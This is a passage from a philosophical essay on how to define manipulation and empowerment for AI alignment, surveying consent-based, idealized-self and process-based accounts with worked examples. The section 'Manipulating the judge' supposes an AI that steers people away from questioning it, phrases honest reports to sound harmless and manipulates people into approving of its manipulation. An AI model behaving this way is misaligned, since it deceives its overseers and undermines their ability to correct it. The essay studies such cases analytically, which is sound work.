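Byrnes thinks that the word "manipulation" partly expresses our disapproval, and therefore prefers to rely on the target's judgment before the influence occurs. A victim of brainwashing would have refused it beforehand, so this test correctly counts brainwashing, the worst case, as manipulation. It also keeps the outcome from affecting whether something counts as manipulation.

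But people would also reject some changes that don't involve manipulation. A man who despises his new neighbors would refuse, if asked beforehand, to let an evening of honest conversation turn him into their friend. If they win him over anyway, they haven't manipulated him. Byrnes notes that even plain facts can change what people want, so a rule against every change that a person would reject in advance would rule out a good deal of education.

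The target also can't assess an argument without hearing it, and once he has heard it, it may already have changed his mind. So he has to judge it by a description, such as "you will hear some things about your neighbors that will make you like them", and that description fits flattery and lies as well as it fits the truth.

### What an idealized self would say

A person may be badly informed or touchy, so a definition could rely on the opinion of an idealized version of her instead of her actual opinion. Byrnes considers a version with infinite time and good circumstances to reflect. An AI would be manipulating the person if it pushed her away from the conclusions this version would reach, and giving her counsel if it pushed her toward them.

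Byrnes questions whether these conclusions exist and whether we would like them. A person with infinite time might go mad, and reflection might lead only some people to true beliefs. The proposal may also be less a definition of manipulation than a different aim for AI, closer to working out what people value and pursuing that.

Even if everyone's reflection ended well, the proposal would also have the problem that it compares conclusions and ignores how people reach them. The patient's idealized copy presumably concludes that he should take his heart medicine, so the nurse's flirting counts as counsel. A teacher in 1500 who honestly argued that the sun goes round the earth would count as a manipulator, because he was pushing his pupils away from what they would have concluded with infinite time.

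One could instead ask whether the idealized self would object to the method. If it objects to the flirting because flirting is manipulation, the definition is circular. If it objects because such influence tends to make its life go worse, the definition depends on welfare. The idealized self may just have a well-informed distaste for such influence, which would avoid both problems, but well-informed people might disagree about flirting as much as everyone else does.

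### Manipulation that people welcome

So far the difficulty has mostly been finding the right objection, but in some cases there may be none. In a 2005 paper, Sarah Buss argued that our obligations not to manipulate or deceive one another have little to do with the value of autonomy. According to the encyclopedia, she argues first that manipulation usually leaves its targets to make their own choices, and indeed relies on their doing so. Second, she denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, since manipulation and deception are pervasive in human life and "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which often involves, and may even require, a good deal of manipulation.

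Buss writes about when manipulation is wrong, but if she is right about love, she has also given a counterexample to defining manipulation by what people would reject. Someone in the early weeks of a romance may know that the other person is arranging chance meetings and taking care not to seem too eager, and she may be glad of it. If she wouldn't reject any of this behavior, a dislike-based definition can't count it as manipulative.

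The encyclopedia gives two replies to Buss. One is that false information and pressure do reduce a person's autonomy in some sense, because they make it harder for her to achieve the ends she has chosen. The other is that manipulation an autonomous person would consent to isn't wrongful. *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler's paper on seduction, also disagrees with Buss about how far autonomy explains what is wrong with deception. But a defender of a dislike-based definition needs to reply that welcome influence isn't manipulation, and neither of the encyclopedia's replies supports that. The reply about consent even assumes that an autonomous person can consent to manipulation.

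Films raise the same question in a simpler form. We pay to have a director frighten us or make us cry, and complain if it doesn't work. The encyclopedia suggests that playing on people's emotions in drama, like misdirection in games and sports, isn't wrong at all. But it's normal to call a film shamelessly manipulative and say you loved it.

### What consent changes

Consent can affect an act in at least two ways. If you let me take your bicycle, I haven't stolen it. If you agree to box with me, I still punch you, but I don't wrong you by doing so. A dislike-based analysis works only if manipulation is like theft, so that an act the target consents to isn't manipulation. The way people talk about films suggests that manipulation is more like punching, and that an act can still be manipulation even if the target consents to it.

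A request for manipulation is a better test case than a film, because film reviewers may use "manipulative" loosely. Suppose a smoker asks his wife to use any trick she likes to get him to quit, and not to tell him which. She makes him feel guilty, flatters him and exaggerates his cough, and he quits without ever minding. It seems natural to say that he asked her to manipulate him and that she did. But if welcome influence can't be manipulation, she couldn't have done what he asked, because his request made her influence welcome.

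One commenter on Byrnes's post, however, argues that people can consent to manipulation, and that it is then guidance, therapy or life coaching. Another replies that quite a few people who consent to coaching or therapy end up feeling manipulated by the coach or therapist. Their consent was a prediction, based on what they knew of the coach, that they would find the changes beneficial, and it didn't cover everything the coach might do. That seems right, so even someone who thinks consent turns manipulation into guidance has to ask what the person consented to.

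The philosopher Patricia Greenspan's account makes good sense of these cases. She thinks the problem with manipulation is that it sets up unfair terms of social exchange, and those terms vary with the relationship. A poker player who bluffs keeps to the terms of the game, but if he bluffs his wife about their debts, he breaks the terms of the marriage. Consent can change whether an influence is unfair by changing the terms, without changing what kind of influence it is.

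Defining manipulation in terms of consent is also awkward. Medical ethicists often require that a patient's consent be free of manipulation. If manipulation is influence without valid consent, and valid consent is consent not obtained by manipulation, we can't understand either one without first understanding the other.

### Trusting one's later opinion

Abram Demski, who writes about the theory of AI, bases his proposal on trust more than on liking. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he defines a relation called endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that learning it would lead her to adopt it. She can endorse his opinion without knowing what it is, just as a chess novice may be ready to copy a grandmaster's move without being able to predict it.

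The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should stand in this relation to their own future opinions. His reflection principle can be written as

$$P_{\text{now}}(X \mid P_{\text{later}}(X) = p) = p.$$

You should give *X* a probability of *p* now, on the supposition that you will later give it a probability of *p*. So your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have later. For example, if you think that tomorrow you are equally likely to put the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 percent or 30 percent, you should put it at 60 percent today.

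The principle has obvious exceptions. You know what you had for lunch yesterday better than you will in a year, so you shouldn't defer to your future self about it. You also shouldn't defer to a future self who is drunk, exhausted or dreaming. Demski points out that the law makes some of the same exceptions, since a contract may be unenforceable if one party was drunk when signing it.

In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Demski suggests calling a way of changing one's opinions legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate if it doesn't. Many people don't want to try heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more. They don't think the craving would show them what is worth wanting. Demski thinks people avoid manipulative AI for a similar reason.

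This version handles several of the cases better than the others do. The woman who won't look at the bank statements would defer to the opinion she would form by looking at them, which is probably why she won't look. Her sister's influence is therefore legitimate, even though it is unwelcome. The despised neighbors' influence may also be legitimate, if the man admits that he would judge them more accurately after talking to them, even without knowing in advance what they will tell him. Brainwashing is not legitimate, because the person had no reason beforehand to trust what she would think afterward.

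Welcome manipulation also becomes less puzzling. After a horror film about sharks, I may have enjoyed every minute and still not trust my estimate of how dangerous it is to swim. Tonya can agree with her later, frightened self that she should stay away from her partner, and still not trust that self's estimate of the danger. And the patient can be fond of the nurse without thinking that he makes better medical decisions when she flirts with him. (Demski extends endorsement from beliefs to decisions, so it can apply to him even if he changed his mind about nothing.)

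This notion of illegitimacy isn't a complete definition of manipulation, and Demski doesn't offer it as one. Forgetting counts as illegitimate even though nobody has manipulated the person who forgets, so a definition would at least have to require that someone influenced the person. The notion may also fail to cover emotional blackmail. If Irving threatens to end their friendship unless Tonya does what he wants, she may think beforehand that giving in will be sensible once he has made the threat. She then defers to her later decision, which makes it legitimate in this sense, though most people would call Irving a manipulator.

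A recruit may be sure that he will see things more clearly after a month with a guru, and be wrong. Demski therefore distinguishes endorsement, which is a person's own estimate of what to trust, from legitimacy in a stricter sense, which is what the person ought to trust. Legitimacy excludes the recruit's mistaken trust, but he no longer sets the standard. Demski expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values, and lists dozens of features that may contribute to it, from logical validity to the absence of a motive for reaching a particular conclusion. This approach doesn't require a theory of welfare, but it does require a view about good reasoning that the person doing the reasoning may not share.

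### Approval by many possible selves

To withhold trust from a later opinion, you need some idea of how you will come to hold it, but you might not have one if the influence is too subtle. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, discusses this problem in an appendix to its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report is about getting an AI to answer questions honestly about things that people can't observe.

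The plan in the appendix begins with a chain of delegation. You can't judge the distant future, but you can judge what happens to you over the next day, such as whether you have eaten or been shot. So you choose which of your possible selves tomorrow you would most like to put in charge. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps the last of them judges what the AI should do today. The weakness is that each person may overlook a manipulation that has no noticeable effect on an otherwise pleasant day.

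One example is a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. Five years after watching it, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote yourself to making them. You never noticed anything wrong, and you now approve of how things turned out. But you could have watched many other advertisements that day, and you had no strong preference among them beforehand. Almost all the people you could have become by watching the others think a life of making paperclips is a bad outcome. The version of you who approves is an exception, and you can discover this without knowing how the advertisement worked.

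A commenter on Byrnes's post, with low confidence, turns this into a rule. The AI may take an action only if your possible long-term future selves, across all the actions it could have taken, like that action on aggregate. If the aggregate is a weighted average, the condition for allowing an action *A* is

$$\sum_{a} w_a\, v_a(A) > 0,$$

where *a* ranges over the actions available, $v_a(A)$ is how much the self who would result from *a* likes *A*, and $w_a$ is the weight that this self receives. In hindsight, by contrast, only $v_A(A)$ counts, which is the opinion of the self that *A* itself produces. Suppose there are a thousand advertisements and equal weights. If 999 selves rate the paperclip advertisement at −1 and the self who saw it rates it at +1, the average is −0.998, and the AI may not show it.

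The commenter also gives an example about how much cats matter morally compared with dogs. Suppose an AI can give you a series of experiences that each move your view toward cats or toward dogs, the first by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. An AI that always chose the experience favoring cats could move you by almost 1. But if experiences favoring dogs are just as available, the views of your possible selves are spread evenly from −1 to +1 around your present view, and most reasonable ways of combining them leave your view where it is.

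Now suppose there is one powerful experience that moves your view by 1 toward cats, and nothing that moves it toward dogs. If "you have the experience eventually" and "you never have it" get equal weight, the average shift is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 0.5.$$

With a weight of 0.1 on having the experience, the shift would be 0.1, and with a weight of 0.9 it would be 0.9, so the result depends on where the weights come from. In the commenter's version, they come from a prior, which is a starting distribution over the actions the AI might take, together with your chosen way of combining the selves. Equal weights are one natural choice. But the experience might deserve less weight if somebody would have to take unusual steps to create it, and more if somebody would have to take unusual steps to shield you from it.

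Your own dislikes don't determine these numbers. Even with equal weights, the numbers depend on how one counts the possibilities. If reading a book, watching a film and visiting a farm count as separate ways to have the experience, three possibilities out of four include it and the average shift is 0.75.

A shift of 0.5 is an odd result in any case. The selves who had the experience moved by 1, and the others didn't move at all. If the experience is learning an important fact about cats, the selves who missed it are ignorant of that fact, and you should presumably move the full 1. If it is a very effective trick, you shouldn't move at all. The average is 0.5 in both cases, because it measures how unusual an influence is among the alternatives, not whether it is a good reason to move.

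The Center acknowledges this problem. Suppose people stay sane only in air of a certain composition and slowly go mad in any other. Most of your possible selves would then be mad, and the average would favor their opinions. The Center responds that the average creates only a presumption, which can be overcome by arguments such as that ordinary air is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. It avoids favoring whatever would happen by default, since that may include manipulation by other people. Instead, it assumes that subtle manipulation is rare because it requires someone to select actions very carefully. This assumption is plausible for the paperclip advertisement, but less so for a society in which most advertisers push people the same way.

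The rule isn't a finished definition, and the authors expect many complications in making it precise. It has one clear advantage over hindsight: a manipulator can't get an action approved merely by winning over the person it affects, because the people who would have existed otherwise also have a vote.

### Manipulating the judge

All these proposals rely on somebody's judgment, and a manipulator can try to influence that judgment too. Two of Byrnes's commenters argue about an AI that mostly wants to do what you want but also likes pink ponies. One suggests asking it to report anything it does that you might consider manipulative. It might reply that it keeps emphasizing how wonderful ponies are, and you could then tell it to stop. The other objects that the AI might steer you away from asking, arrange for somebody more easygoing to ask, or choose its methods so that the honest answer sounds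 harmless. You would then approve of everything it told you, although you would be appalled now if you could see the whole process.

Demski similarly warns that an AI that treats all future human feedback as legitimate has nothing to stop it from manipulating people into approving of the manipulation. Demski proposes training the AI to discount feedback that comes from manipulating people. This may be good advice for engineers, who can use examples of manipulation without defining it. But a definition that discounted such feedback would be circular, because manipulation would be influence that the target would reject if nobody had manipulated her into accepting it.

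One can try to stop the regress by using the judgment the target had before this influencer reached her, but earlier influencers had already shaped that judgment. The Center accepts something like this for its chain of delegates. Small errors at each step could send the whole process off course, but the Center considers this an unavoidable risk that people already run, since everyone has to choose today what sort of person to become tomorrow. The Center may be right that we can live with the risk, but it doesn't follow that the first judgment in the chain is a good place to start.

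Suppose a woman grew up in a cult that taught her that doubts are a sickness caused by outsiders. Her brother, who has left, shows her the leader's accounts and introduces her to other people who got out. She would have rejected this beforehand, and she would have dismissed her later opinion as a symptom of the sickness. If her earlier judgment is the standard, her brother is manipulating her and the cult is protecting her from manipulation. To get the opposite answer, we have to discount her judgment because of how the cult produced it, and that requires a test of acceptable ways to change someone's mind that doesn't depend on her judgment.

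## Manipulation defined by how the influence works

The cult and the brother both try to change the woman's mind, but most people would say that only the cult manipulates her. A process-based analysis has to explain the difference by what they do to her, or how they choose to do it, without appealing to her welfare or opinion. Beneficial manipulation should then be easy to recognize, because the definition doesn't depend on the result. But it is hard to find something that guilt trips, flattery, nagging and misleading statistics have in common and that honest advice lacks.

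### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. They count influence as hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. They add that manipulators succeed only if their targets stay unaware.

This fits Facebook's experiment, which users could hardly have noticed. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since people who argue with you or threaten you want you to notice. It applies whether the influence harms or benefits people, so it covers any users whom Facebook made happier. The nurse's case fits less well, because her flirting isn't hard to spot, and whether she manipulated her patient would depend on how alert he was.

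Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation* (2021), collects cases in which the manipulator doesn't hide the manipulation. One is the guilt trip that Janice's father uses to keep her at home. In another, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide why. She relapses, and he gets the promotion.

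Some philosophers reply that manipulators can act openly as long as they hide their intentions or could plausibly deny them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he is doing or why.

Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence account, a trick isn't manipulation if the target sees through it. Suppose a car salesman asks a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think of the car, and the buyer recognizes the appeal to his pride. On this account, the salesman hasn't manipulated him. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on the target, and could lead governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. But the account can say that the salesman tried and failed to manipulate the buyer, just as a liar whom nobody believes has tried and failed to deceive. The father's guilt trip is a bigger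 problem for the account because it works without being hidden.

### Leading people away from ideals

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them when, and only when, they are relevant. Desires should match what people believe they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers further from these settings.

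For example, suppose Jill is worried about possible layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack discuss whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. He says nothing false, but he makes her focus on something irrelevant. In another example, B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They made him want to do something he didn't think he had reason to do.

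For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to push, whatever the technique. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what she believes she has reason to do is practicing therapy. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, so that you will give their suffering the weight he thinks it deserves, is using moral persuasion. Allowing for such cases gives Noggle's account an advantage over any definition that lists forbidden techniques.

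Noggle considers whether the ideals that count are objective, the target's or the influencer's, and prefers the influencer's. People disagree about how much anger or worry a situation objectively calls for, and he doubts that anyone can settle such disputes. He compares manipulation with lying. You lie if you assert what you believe to be false, even if it happens to be true. Similarly, you act manipulatively if you try to move people away from what you consider ideal for them, even if you are wrong about what that is. Influencers can then know whether they are acting manipulatively, so it makes sense to tell them not to.

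This answer implies that a racist who stirs up fears he sincerely thinks are justified isn't manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this, and adds that sincere racism may be worse than manipulation. The case of Janice's father is harder to dismiss. In Barnhill's version, as Klenk quotes it, he sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. So he isn't manipulating her on Noggle's account, although Barnhill and Klenk both treat him as a clear manipulator.

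Objective ideals give the expected answer about the father, provided that Janice's guilt really is excessive. But they also catch people who are merely mistaken. The teacher in 1500 who taught in good faith that the sun goes round the earth gave his pupils a false belief, so he manipulated them unless the definition also considers what he intended. According to the encyclopedia, Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose ideals count. (Whether ideals of either kind bring value judgments back in is a separate question.)

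Noggle's account can count an act as manipulative even when it benefits the person manipulated. The nurse wants her patient to give too much weight to pleasing her when he makes a decision about his heart. Irving makes Tonya more afraid of her partner than he thinks she should be. Both act manipulatively, whatever the outcome, and Noggle doesn't need Barnhill's self-interest clause, under which Irving's act didn't count as manipulation. Noggle also thinks it might sometimes be permissible to put someone into a worse state of mind as a step toward a better one.

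Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, since paternalists want people to do what the paternalists think there is good reason to do. But Noggle's ideals apply to states of mind, and a person can do the right thing in a bad state of mind. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, has a better example, in which a school cafeteria manager puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat salad, but he doesn't seem to want them to choose it for a bad reason, which is at most a side effect. If he is manipulating them, Noggle's account doesn't count it as manipulation.

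### Failing to track reasons

Many philosophers have thought that manipulation bypasses or subverts people's reason. Gorin uses the example of Jones, a presidential candidate, to show that manipulation needn't bypass reason. Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very skeptical that God exists, but he quotes Scripture in his speeches so that they will think he is one of them. He is plausibly manipulating them, yet his plan depends on their reasoning. They have to infer from the quotations that he shares their values, and from this that they have a reason to vote for him.

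Jones gives his voters a false impression, so one could still say that he subverts their reason. Gorin therefore turns to people who offer good reasons. Candidate Green is running only because of global warming, but she can't win if she campaigns mainly on that. She learns from polling experts what voters want on other issues, adopts those positions and argues for them persuasively. Gorin stipulates that they are also the right positions. Her voters follow good arguments to sound conclusions, but Gorin thinks she still manipulates them. In a simpler case, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he tells you only the truth and gives you only sensible advice until then, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie.

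In 2018 Gorin proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Such influence can still match the reasons by coincidence. Green, for example, argued for the right policies but would have argued for the wrong ones if they had been more popular.

These two cases are less clear than that of Jones. Green seems manipulative mostly because she plays down what she intends to do. The man with the lie may only be preparing to manipulate you. And not caring whether the reasons you offer are good ones for your audience can't be enough to make what you do manipulation. Klenk mentions a marketer who puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a new medicine and doesn't care about the aims of everyone who reads it. She isn't manipulating anyone, though her motives may be no better than Green's.

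Gorin accepts that manipulation can be beneficial, and thinks that some of it isn't wrong. In one case, a severely depressed patient finds it hard to make the decision that fits her own considered judgment, so her doctor presents the odds in whichever way will get her to make it. He tracks her reasons in choosing which decision to steer her toward, but not in how he steers her. If this is manipulation, as Gorin thinks, "failing to track reasons" has to mean that the influence doesn't work by leading her to her reasons, even if the influencer has them in mind.

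It also matters whether these are the reasons a person believes they have or the reasons there really are. Another of Gorin's characters, Jacques, firmly believes that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments against God's existence, intending to make him kill himself, and Jacques does. Jacques responded to the reasons he believed he had, but probably not to the reasons there really were.

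Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, as the encyclopedia reports it, can deal with the case of the depressed patient. Renzo thinks that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. People fall short if they don't do what they have reason to do, or if they do it for the wrong reason. The nurse's patient does the right thing for the wrong reason, so the nurse manipulates him. Renzo thinks manipulators need their targets' reasoning and turn it against itself, rather than bypassing it. Green and the man with the lie are counterexamples to this account if they manipulate anyone, since their targets do the right thing for good reasons. *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, an earlier talk by Renzo, started from how well-functioning agents should ideally exercise their agency and treated manipulation as a distinctive interference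 with that process.

For Renzo, manipulation is wrong because manipulators use other people's capacity for choice to serve their own ends. He argues that this is true even of paternalists such as Irving, who serves Tonya's ends. Paternalists make it their own end that the target achieve her goal, and impose that end on her instead of leaving her free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

This may explain why Irving wrongs Tonya, but it can't be what makes him a manipulator. A friend who uses honest arguments to stop her from going back has the same end as Irving but doesn't interfere with how she weighs her reasons. The smoker who asked his wife to trick him into quitting chose both the goal and the method, so she imposes nothing on him. Yet he quits for bad reasons, as she planned. Renzo's definition implies that she manipulates him, but his explanation of why manipulation is wrong doesn't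 seem to apply to her, and both results seem right.

### Careless influence

Noggle and Renzo think that manipulators want something to go wrong in the target's mind. Klenk thinks that manipulators needn't care about this either way. On his account, you aim to manipulate someone if you want her to do, think or feel something and don't care whether your method shows her any reasons she may have for it. A car salesman may be sure that a customer has good reason to buy the car. He still manipulates her if he chooses his sales talk because it works and would have chosen it even if it showed her none of those reasons.

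The cafeteria manager is a manipulator under Klenk's definition even if he doesn't want to spoil his pupils' reasoning. So are parents who say whatever will get a child to put on a coat. They care about the child's reasons but not about revealing them. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, and he intends his definition to be neutral on whether it is. The nurse fits the definition whether the bottle contains the right pill or the wrong one.

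Carelessness also explains how people can manipulate others without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Klenk can count her as a manipulator because, in his view, people consumed by a need to get what they want may never notice how they go about it.

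Klenk contrasts his account with the one in Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025), which describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Klenk objects that we often have good reason to think, feel or act without reflecting. Someone who shouts "Duck!" gives you no time to deliberate, but he does reveal a reason to duck.

The main problem with Klenk's account is that it counts much of ordinary life as manipulation. The man who wears cologne on a date wants the other person to like him, and has probably never asked himself whether the smell reveals any reason to. Klenk allows that feelings and appearances can reveal reasons, and wearing cologne may reveal that the man takes the date seriously. But the definition depends on whether he cared about revealing this, and he may just have wanted to smell nice. Klenk could accept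 that this is manipulation, since he doesn't use the word as a criticism. The encyclopedia's reply to such moves is that we would then need to know what distinguishes the manipulation people object to from the rest.

### The problem of pressure

Pressure is a problem for all these accounts because it needn't involve a trick. Klenk gives the example of Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. He isn't hiding anything. If he means it, she has no false belief and her alarm is appropriate. If she eats the lunch, she may be doing what she has most reason to do, and doing it for the right reason. Yet this is emotional blackmail, which most people would call manipulation.

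Klenk thinks his account covers Mark, who just uses whatever works, but this is hard to reconcile with how Klenk distinguishes manipulation from coercion. In his view, coercers care a great deal about reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to obey. Mark's threat works the same way, and he would have no use for it if it didn't show Carola a reason to eat.

One solution is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defended a similar definition, in which manipulation involves either deception or playing on a person's weakness. This covers more cases, but doesn't explain why trickery and pressure are the same kind of thing. Greenspan suggests that manipulation has elements of both coercion and deception, but this leaves out peer pressure without deception and misdirection without pressure.

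In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against your own better judgment. Suppose a father thinks that his daughter shouldn't have a new phone yet. She nags him for a week until he gives in and buys it, even though he still thinks he shouldn't.

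The nurse's patient may have made this kind of mistake. If he still thought he shouldn't take the medicine when he swallowed it, he acted against his own judgment and benefited from doing so. So Noggle's new account allows for beneficial manipulation by pressure as well as by trickery.

In the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, which he also wrote, Noggle cites Shlomo Cohen on whether pressure really works through akrasia and says it remains to be seen whether the claim is convincing. There are good reasons to doubt it. If the father decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, he acts on his own judgment and may well be right. Carola probably thinks that keeping her husband safe is worth a bad lunch. Noggle could reply that these cases involve pressure but not manipulation. That answer is acceptable in the father's case, but it would mean that Mark is a manipulator only if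 his wife is weak-willed.

Cohen's own view, in a 2025 book, is that manipulation has no strict definition. To see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How apt the comparison is depends on features such as hidden methods, the use of psychological weaknesses and effects the target doesn't want. Cohen can therefore count Mark as a manipulator without saying that Carola made a mistake. But his view isn't purely about process, because his list of features includes unwanted effects.

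### True evidence that misleads

True statements alone can also trick someone, as when reports of plane crashes keep them from flying. *How much can value learning be disentangled*, a forum post about AI systems that learn what people value, notes that honest explainers and clever manipulators both simplify, leave out details and emphasize whatever will help. The post suggests that the only difference may be whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. A commenter replies with an example of a person who makes a worse choice even though her beliefs have improved.

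Suppose you have to choose between two investments, A and B. You are too optimistic about both, but you have them in the right order. An adviser then shows you a long and accurate record of B's returns, and nothing about A:

| | A | B | Your choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average return | 1/2 | 2/3 | |
| What you expect at first | 1 | 2 | B |
| What you expect after seeing B's record | 1 | about 2/3 | A |

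The record needn't even be long. In the commenter's example, your uncertainty about each option has a variance of 1. If individual returns also have a variance of 1, and the *n* returns you see average 2/3, your new estimate for B is

$$\frac{2 + \tfrac{2}{3}n}{1 + n}.$$

This equals 1 when *n* is 3, so four observations are enough to make you switch. Meanwhile your beliefs become more accurate. If we measure their error by adding up the squared distances from the truth, it starts at

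$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 2.03$$

and falls toward 0.25. But by switching you lose 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 on average.

The commenter thinks that doing this intentionally should count as manipulation. Compare an adviser who knows all the figures and earns a commission on A with an honest adviser who has records only for B and shows you what she has:

| Account | Adviser on commission | Honest adviser |
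|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulation if you can't easily tell how the selection affects you | The same |
| Ideals as the influencer sees them | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Objective ideals, whatever the intention | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Deliberate failure to track reasons | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Reasoning turned against itself | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
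| Careless influence | Unclear | Not manipulation |
| Induced mistakes | Manipulation | Manipulation, unless the influencer has to intend the mistake |

Klenk's account is unclear about the adviser on commission because "revealing reasons" could mean revealing some genuine consideration or revealing enough for people to assess their situation adequately. B's disappointing record is a genuine consideration in favor of A. If the adviser would never use a method that didn't reveal some genuine consideration, then he doesn't disregard whether his method reveals reasons in the first sense, and Klenk's 2021 definition seems not to count him as a manipulator. But in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk also describes manipulators as not caring whether their methods help people assess their situation adequately. That description fits this adviser, who knows that he is telling you only part of what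 is relevant. Noggle's 1996 account doesn't need this clarification, because it counts intentionally leaving out relevant information as a way of leading people astray.

Now suppose the adviser on commission is wrong about A, which really returns 3/4. He shows you the same record with the same aim, and you switch to A, but this time you gain 1/12. He thinks he has misled you, so on Noggle's account he acted manipulatively, just as a liar lies even if his story happens to be true. Judged by objective ideals, your new belief that A is better is correct, and the only remaining fault is that the evidence was one-sided. This is a reason to prefer the influencer's ideals, because a fact about A that neither of you knows shouldn't affect whether he manipulated you.

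Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a well-meant counterpart. Someone wants to persuade you of a conclusion she considers true and justified, and she deliberately leaves out a true fact because she fears it would mislead you. Breakey calls this kind of omission rational manipulation. Suppose an adviser knows both averages but has records only for B, and you won't believe anything without a record. If she hides B's record, you keep a wildly optimistic belief about B and make the right choice. This is a hard case for Noggle because the adviser keeps you from a true and relevant belief to protect another true belief, that B is better, and his account doesn't rank the two.

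### The indifference test

Both the adviser on commission and the one who hides B's record care which investment you choose. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers a proposal that AI should instead give people relevant information without having any preference about what they end up wanting. The information may still change their minds, but the AI won't have chosen it to change them in a particular direction. More generally, someone who influences you isn't manipulating you if they are indifferent to what you decide.

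The test clears an honest adviser who doesn't mind what you choose. "What the target decides" has to include decisions such as whether to come back, since a fortune-teller may not care whether her client gets married as long as the client is frightened enough to return next week. The test can only clear people, because wanting someone to decide a certain way isn't enough to make you a manipulator. The brother of the woman in the cult, for example, wants very much for her to leave.

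This indifference differs from the carelessness that Klenk describes, in which the manipulator typically cares what you decide but not whether you see reasons for it. In an abstract for PhilTech Talks, he argues that "mere indifference" can itself be a form of manipulation, because it can disrupt the conditions people need to be attuned to reasons.

Byrnes rejects the indifference proposal because good teachers aren't indifferent. He wants future AI to explain important and surprising truths to people, and doubts it could do this without caring whether they understood. A good explainer notices where you are confused and works out how to clear it up. She is trying to produce a particular state of mind, and because beliefs and desires are entangled, she may also change what you want. *How much can value learning be disentangled* goes further, concluding that rewarding an AI for our understanding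 means rewarding it for manipulating us. One commenter asks whether a teacher who wants a student to understand is then manipulating the student.

The teacher obviously isn't a manipulator. The indifference test doesn't imply that she is, but it doesn't rule it out either, so it is of little use for telling good teachers apart from manipulators.

Perhaps a teacher can care how accurate your beliefs are without manipulating you, as long as she doesn't care what you do with them. Suppose such a teacher can show you the record of only one investment. A's record would reduce the error in your beliefs from 2.03 to about 1.78, and B's would reduce it to about 0.25, so she shows you B's, and you switch to the worse investment. She isn't manipulating you, but she has given you the same evidence as the adviser on commission, and you might wish she had cared more about your decision. Another commenter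 suggests choosing the facts that would be most valuable to the listener. The reply is that telling people something true that only makes them sadder would then seem to count as manipulation, which is hard to believe.

A more promising repair lets the teacher care about the conclusion, as long as she wants students to reach it only if the reasons support it. A geometry teacher wants her students to conclude that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but she wouldn't want this if the proof were faulty. The nurse also passes this version of the test. She wants her patient to take the pill because it will protect his heart, and she would stop him if the pharmacy called about the mix-up. But she was relying on her patient liking her, while the geometry teacher would be disappointed if her students accepted the theorem only because they liked her.

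## Power defined by interests or by satisfied desires

However we classify the nurse's flirting, it gave her some power over her patient, because it got him to swallow a pill he had refused. Empowerment is an increase in power, so defining it requires defining power. Here too, some theorists refer to people's interests or desires in their definitions and others don't.

*Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* (Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall, 2018) adapts a formula for empowerment from the philosopher Gerald MacCallum's analysis of freedom. In this formula, an empowered agent *x* can reach an outcome *z* despite a barrier *y*. Analyses of empowerment differ in which outcomes they allow for *z*. A welfare-based analysis allows only outcomes that are good for *x*, a desire-based analysis allows only outcomes that *x* wants, and a capacity-based analysis allows any outcome.

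### Why mention welfare or desire at all

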